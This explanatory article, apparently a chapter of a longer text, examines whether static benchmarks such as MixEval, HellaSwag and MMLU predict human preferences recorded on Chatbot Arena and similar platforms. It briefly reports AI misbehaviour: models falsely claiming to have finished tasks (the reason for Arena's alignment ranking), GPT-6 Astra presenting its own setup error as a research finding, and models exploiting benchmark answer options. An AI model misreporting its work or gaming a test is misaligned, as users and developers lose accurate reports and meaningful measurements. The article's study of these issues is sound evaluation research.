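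The company behind Chatbot Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts annualized revenue from this service at $100 million in June. Customers include AI developers, who pay for detailed analysis of visitors' feedback. The company therefore has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from developers it ranks, although that alone doesn't show that paying customers get better ranks. Outsiders can check the public votes but not how the company handles private ones.

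Arena now has separate rankings for web design, search, documents, images, video and agents, and some of them are no longer based only on votes. For agents, Arena also measures how reliably they use typed computer commands. It used to apply fixed rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault, but these sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. An LLM judge has made that decision since October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

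The same month, Arena introduced a ranking for alignment, here meaning whether a model behaves as people expect. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the ranking covers doing things the user didn't request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI had several models near the top of the first version, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. An ordinary vote can miss a false claim of completion, because a user may be pleased with the report and discover only later that the work wasn't finished.

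### Different voters, different work

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and the topics of the prompts suggest they were right. Singh and colleagues cite a count of topics in 33,000 Arena prompts, which found dozens that mentioned Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which excluded people who wanted help with a long contract.

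For its rival ranking, Scale AI tries to collect votes during ordinary use, when people have come to get something done rather than to test models. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare a reply from the model they are using with one from another model chosen at random. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model with corrections for length, formatting and loading time, since a faster reply may win votes for its speed. Scale AI also groups results by users' level of education, which can show whether different people prefer different models. To make the voters representative of the public, Scale AI would have to recruit them in the right proportions.

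Other platforms specialise in one kind of work. Copilot Arena asks programmers to choose between code suggestions while they write software, and SciArena collects votes on long answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) covers whole data-analysis projects, from preparing the data to a finished report. It records voters' reasons, along with facts such as whether the analysis ran properly. Researchers can use these details to check whether voters preferred a report for its sound analysis or only for its appearance.

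### What people judge besides the reply

People who choose an assistant for daily use consider more than its replies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users of seven assistants in late 2025. Users chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, DeepSeek because other people recommended it, and Grok for its policy on what it will discuss. Of these reasons, Arena's votes mainly measure the quality of answers. They don't measure price or how well an assistant works with a person's other software, and the site gives every model the same interface.

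Users in the survey were about equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. But the main sample included only 59 Claude users and 58 DeepSeek users, too few to rule out modest differences. Most respondents came from online technology communities, so they probably resemble Arena's voters more than the general public. More than four-fifths used at least two assistants, which suggests that many people don't need to pick a single best one.

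Habit also affected ratings. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. Arena removes the effect of this loyalty by hiding the assistants' names. This makes the comparison of replies fairer, but the votes then reflect less accurately why people keep using a product.

The two most common frustrations in the survey were invented facts and refusals caused by content filters. An Arena voter sees a refusal at once and can vote against it, but an invented court case or study may look real until the user tries to find it after voting.

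## How well do static scores predict which models people prefer?

Collecting votes on every new model takes people and time, so it is useful to know whether static tests already predict the results. If they do, it matters much less that the tests look nothing like a conversation. To check this, researchers correlate the static scores of a group of chat assistants with people's ratings of their replies.

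### Four Llama models and 160 benchmarks

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with human evaluations for four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at Meta. They ran the models on 160 benchmarks, counting parts of some tests separately, such as MMLU's subjects.

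Paid annotators then compared each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single requests and about 2,000 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. One user asked how to make minestrone soup, and another asked for a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space". At least three people rated each pair of replies on a seven-point scale, and averaging the ratings by kind of request gave each model 55 scores.

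Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores. The best predictors included HellaSwag, the school science questions in ARC, and several MMLU subjects, among them nutrition, sociology and moral scenarios. QuAC, a conversational task rejected for SuperGLUE because of its unusual format, also did well. The weakest predictors included the science problems in SciBench, the hate-speech test ETHOS, and COPA, which is part of SuperGLUE.

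For five kinds of request, people's ratings did not generally rise with benchmark scores. Ratings for open questions and for language help, such as rewording a note, were unrelated to most benchmarks. Ratings for safety and for two kinds of adversarial prompt, which try to draw out harmful or dishonest replies, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. A developer who tracked only benchmark scores would have missed this decline. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate.

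The study has thousands of ratings but only four models, so every correlation rests on four points. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two unrelated quantities across four points is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Out of 160 benchmarks unrelated to a given human score, about 16 would correlate with it above 0.9 or below −0.9. Chance alone could therefore explain why every human score correlated with some benchmark, positively or negatively.

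The same problem affects the team's analysis of what lies behind the correlations. They found three underlying dimensions, which they read as general ability plus subtler factors such as safety and specialised knowledge. But four models can't produce more than three dimensions, because a correlation ignores each test's average, which leaves only three independent numbers per test.

A likely explanation for the main result is that larger Llama 2 models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any test that improve with size will correlate with people's ratings. The number of parameters might have predicted those ratings just as well. Chance can't explain the result, because it would produce as many negative correlations as positive ones.

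Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into them. Estimating the ratings of the 13-billion-parameter model from those of its smaller and larger relatives is fairly easy. Choosing between a Llama model and a rival of the same size is harder, and the experiment didn't test that.

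### Matching exam questions to web queries

In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared a far more varied group of models and built a new test from existing benchmarks. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found about two million questions and requests written by people. They took a sample of these and, for each one, picked the most similar question from a pool of 18 benchmarks, including MMLU, BoolQ and HellaSwag.

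The resulting test, MixEval, has 4,000 questions with reference answers. Nearly a third come from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that a model answers in its own words, and about a fifth come from MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo marks the written answers against the reference answers and identifies which option a model chose on multiple-choice questions. A harder version, MixEval-Hard, has 1,000 of the questions, mostly ones that models got wrong. Mistakes by strong models counted for more in the selection.

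Matching user requests with benchmark questions preserves the topic better than the task. For example, a request for a minestrone recipe might be matched with a quiz question about which country the soup comes from. A model could answer that question correctly and still write a bad recipe.

Even so, MixEval ranked models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did. The table gives rank correlations with Arena ratings.

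| Test | Content | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | Difficult questions from MixEval | 0.96 |
| MixEval | Benchmark questions matched to web queries | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 0.78 |
| ARC, easy part | School science questions | 0.58 |
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.37 |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 0.28 |

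GSM8K predicted the votes far better than BoolQ, even though BoolQ's questions come from real Google searches and few people ask an assistant GSM8K questions such as how long it takes to make 60 snowballs. This supports the case for static tests. Breadth seemed to help, since 10 of 13 general benchmarks had correlations above 0.5, compared with 1 of 8 specialised ones.

These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because Ni and colleagues took the older benchmarks' scores from other leaderboards, which covered different groups of models. Some pairs of tests had fewer than 15 models in common. Their control allows a better comparison, because they drew questions at random from the same benchmarks as MixEval, in the same proportions. This mixture predicted votes clearly less well than MixEval, so mixing many benchmarks wasn't enough, and the choice of individual questions also mattered.

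The MixEval paper has weaker evidence for another conclusion, that people's preferences depend more on what a model learns in its initial training than on its later training for conversation. It bases this on a correlation of 0.95 between the MixEval scores of base models and those of their chat versions. But nobody voted on the base models' replies, so this correlation doesn't measure preferences. It may only mean that MixEval barely measures the effects of conversational training.

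### High correlation, wrong order at the top

Static scores can correlate almost perfectly with people's preferences across a wide range of models and still be useless for choosing between the best ones. Suppose ten models each have an exam score and a rating from voters. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Exam score | Rating from votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.3 | 1392 |
| B | 90.1 | 1398 |
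| C | 89.8 | 1405 |
| D | 89.6 | 1410 |
| E | 82.0 | 1330 |
| F | 75.0 | 1270 |
| G | 66.0 | 1200 |
| H | 55.0 | 1120 |
| I | 44.0 | 1040 |
| J | 33.0 | 950 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 0.999, and the rank correlation is 0.88. The exam scores put 39 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as the voters did. The other six are all the pairs among A, B, C and D, which the exam scores rank in exactly the reverse order, so the model with the highest exam score is the voters' least favourite of the four.

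This happens because the models at the bottom have the most influence on the result of the calculation. The ratings run from 950 to 1410, so a prediction error of 20 points is small for the group as a whole. But the top four models differ by only 18 points, so the same error can put them in any order.

Ni and colleagues' scores for individual models show the same pattern in practice. Of the 44 models, 34 had Arena ratings. The first row below gives the published correlations, and the other two are calculated from those scores and a slightly later set of ratings.

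| Models | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Ten highest on Arena | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Four highest on Arena | −0.60 | 0.20 |

MixEval-Hard still predicts voters' ranking well among the top ten models, which is stronger support for static tests than the correlation for the whole group. It fails only among the top four: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Four models can come in just 24 orders, so neither figure in the last row means much by itself. Voters hardly separated these models either. Gemini, GPT-4 Turbo and Opus were within 10 rating points of one another, so the highest of them would win only about 51% of votes against the lowest, and picking the wrong one would have made little difference to most people.

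Voters can also prefer one of two models that score about the same on a test. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored 79.7 on MixEval and were 0.2 points apart on MixEval-Hard. On Arena, Haiku led by 76 points, enough to win about 61% of votes between the two.

All these figures concern how models rank. ChatBench showed that rankings are easier to predict than whether a person will answer a particular question correctly with a model's help.

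### Top of the index, below the standard for the job

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

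The test used work tasks. Nobody held an ordinary conversation with the models or voted for the one they preferred, so a model that fails the test could still be a good assistant. But the result shows that a model can lead an index of benchmarks and still not be good enough for a particular job.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, held in October, and how the work was scored. Each score is the share of criteria met, using the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in that round, with an average of 65% each, and were nearly tied on the index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch would still have rejected the work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

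Lee also shows that a combined score can hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on programming.

Epoch's work tests also have limits. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one task could move an average by up to nine points. Results also depend on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to have the most impact, while Epoch used work its own staff do, so neither set of tasks represents work in general.

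Some of the failures suggest why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A model can't make that mistake on an exam question, because someone else has already set up the problem.

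### A good predictor can be a poor measure

Even a test that predicts votes well may not measure what its name suggests. In the Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Adam Mahdi, quoted by the University of Oxford, says the work shows that many evaluations "fail to measure what they claim to measure". That overstates the finding, because a test may still be valid even if its paper offers no evidence that it is. The review also didn't examine whether the scores predict anything.

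HellaSwag is meant to test common sense, but a small model trained to look only at the answer options could score 87%, so it is hard to defend as a measure of common sense. Yet it was among the best predictors of people's ratings of the four Llama models. Someone who only wants to predict ratings can use it as long as its predictions remain accurate.

A static score that predicts people's preferences now may soon stop predicting them. If training taught a model to exploit the answer options in HellaSwag, its score would rise, but people would like its replies no better than before. This kind of exploitation is harder on a test that requires the ability it is meant to measure, so even a buyer who cares only about prediction has some reason to care about construct validity.

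### What fixed tests do well

Static tests are cheap. Ni and colleagues report that MixEval takes about 6% of the time and money needed for MMLU, which is also scored automatically. They estimate that rating one model on Chatbot Arena costs about $2,936, based on 5 cents a vote. That would buy nearly 59,000 votes, far more than a usable rating needs, and 3,000 votes would cost $150. But collecting votes still requires finding people and waiting for them, while a program can score a static test at any time.

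Using the same questions every time also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on MMLU's 14,079 questions. The new version gets 300 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 200 wrong that the old one got right. Its score rises by only 0.7 points, but if the versions were equally good, chance would almost never split those 500 questions so unevenly. If each version had answered its own set of equally hard questions, and both scored around 70%, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Chatbot Arena has this disadvantage because each model answers different requests from different people.

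Keeping the questions fixed leads to contamination. Ni and colleagues try to avoid this by matching new web queries to their pool of benchmark questions, which takes under a minute. When they made five versions of MixEval this way, 85% of the questions in a typical pair of versions appeared in only one of them, yet the scores of five test models varied by only about a third of a point. Replacing the questions therefore loses little precision, but it doesn't help much against a model that has seen the whole pool, because the new questions come from the same public benchmarks.

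Fixed tests are especially useful while a model is still in training. A developer can run MMLU on a base model every few days to check whether it is learning, long before it can hold a conversation for people to vote on. If the score stops rising or suddenly drops, the developer can look for the cause before spending more on the run. For this purpose, the score only has to change when the model gains or loses knowledge, even if it doesn't predict votes.

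A sound answer key is more reliable than a quick impression for judging facts, calculations and whether a program runs. When graduate students with a search engine rechecked Arena votes, they found factual errors that voters had missed. A test that agreed perfectly with the voters would not have penalized those errors either, so some disagreement between exam scores and votes is a strength of the exams.

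These strengths make static tests suitable for comparing models that differ widely, or for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. A company could use them to cut thirty candidate models to four, or to check that a cheaper, compressed version hasn't lost its knowledge of tax law. To choose among the last four, it would be better to have its own staff or customers try them on their usual requests.

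Static benchmark scores can help shortlist models only if the benchmark covers the intended use. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* identified suitable benchmarks for four of six common uses of assistants, but none for reviewing someone's work. A school that wants an assistant to comment on essays would therefore have to involve teachers in choosing one from the start.
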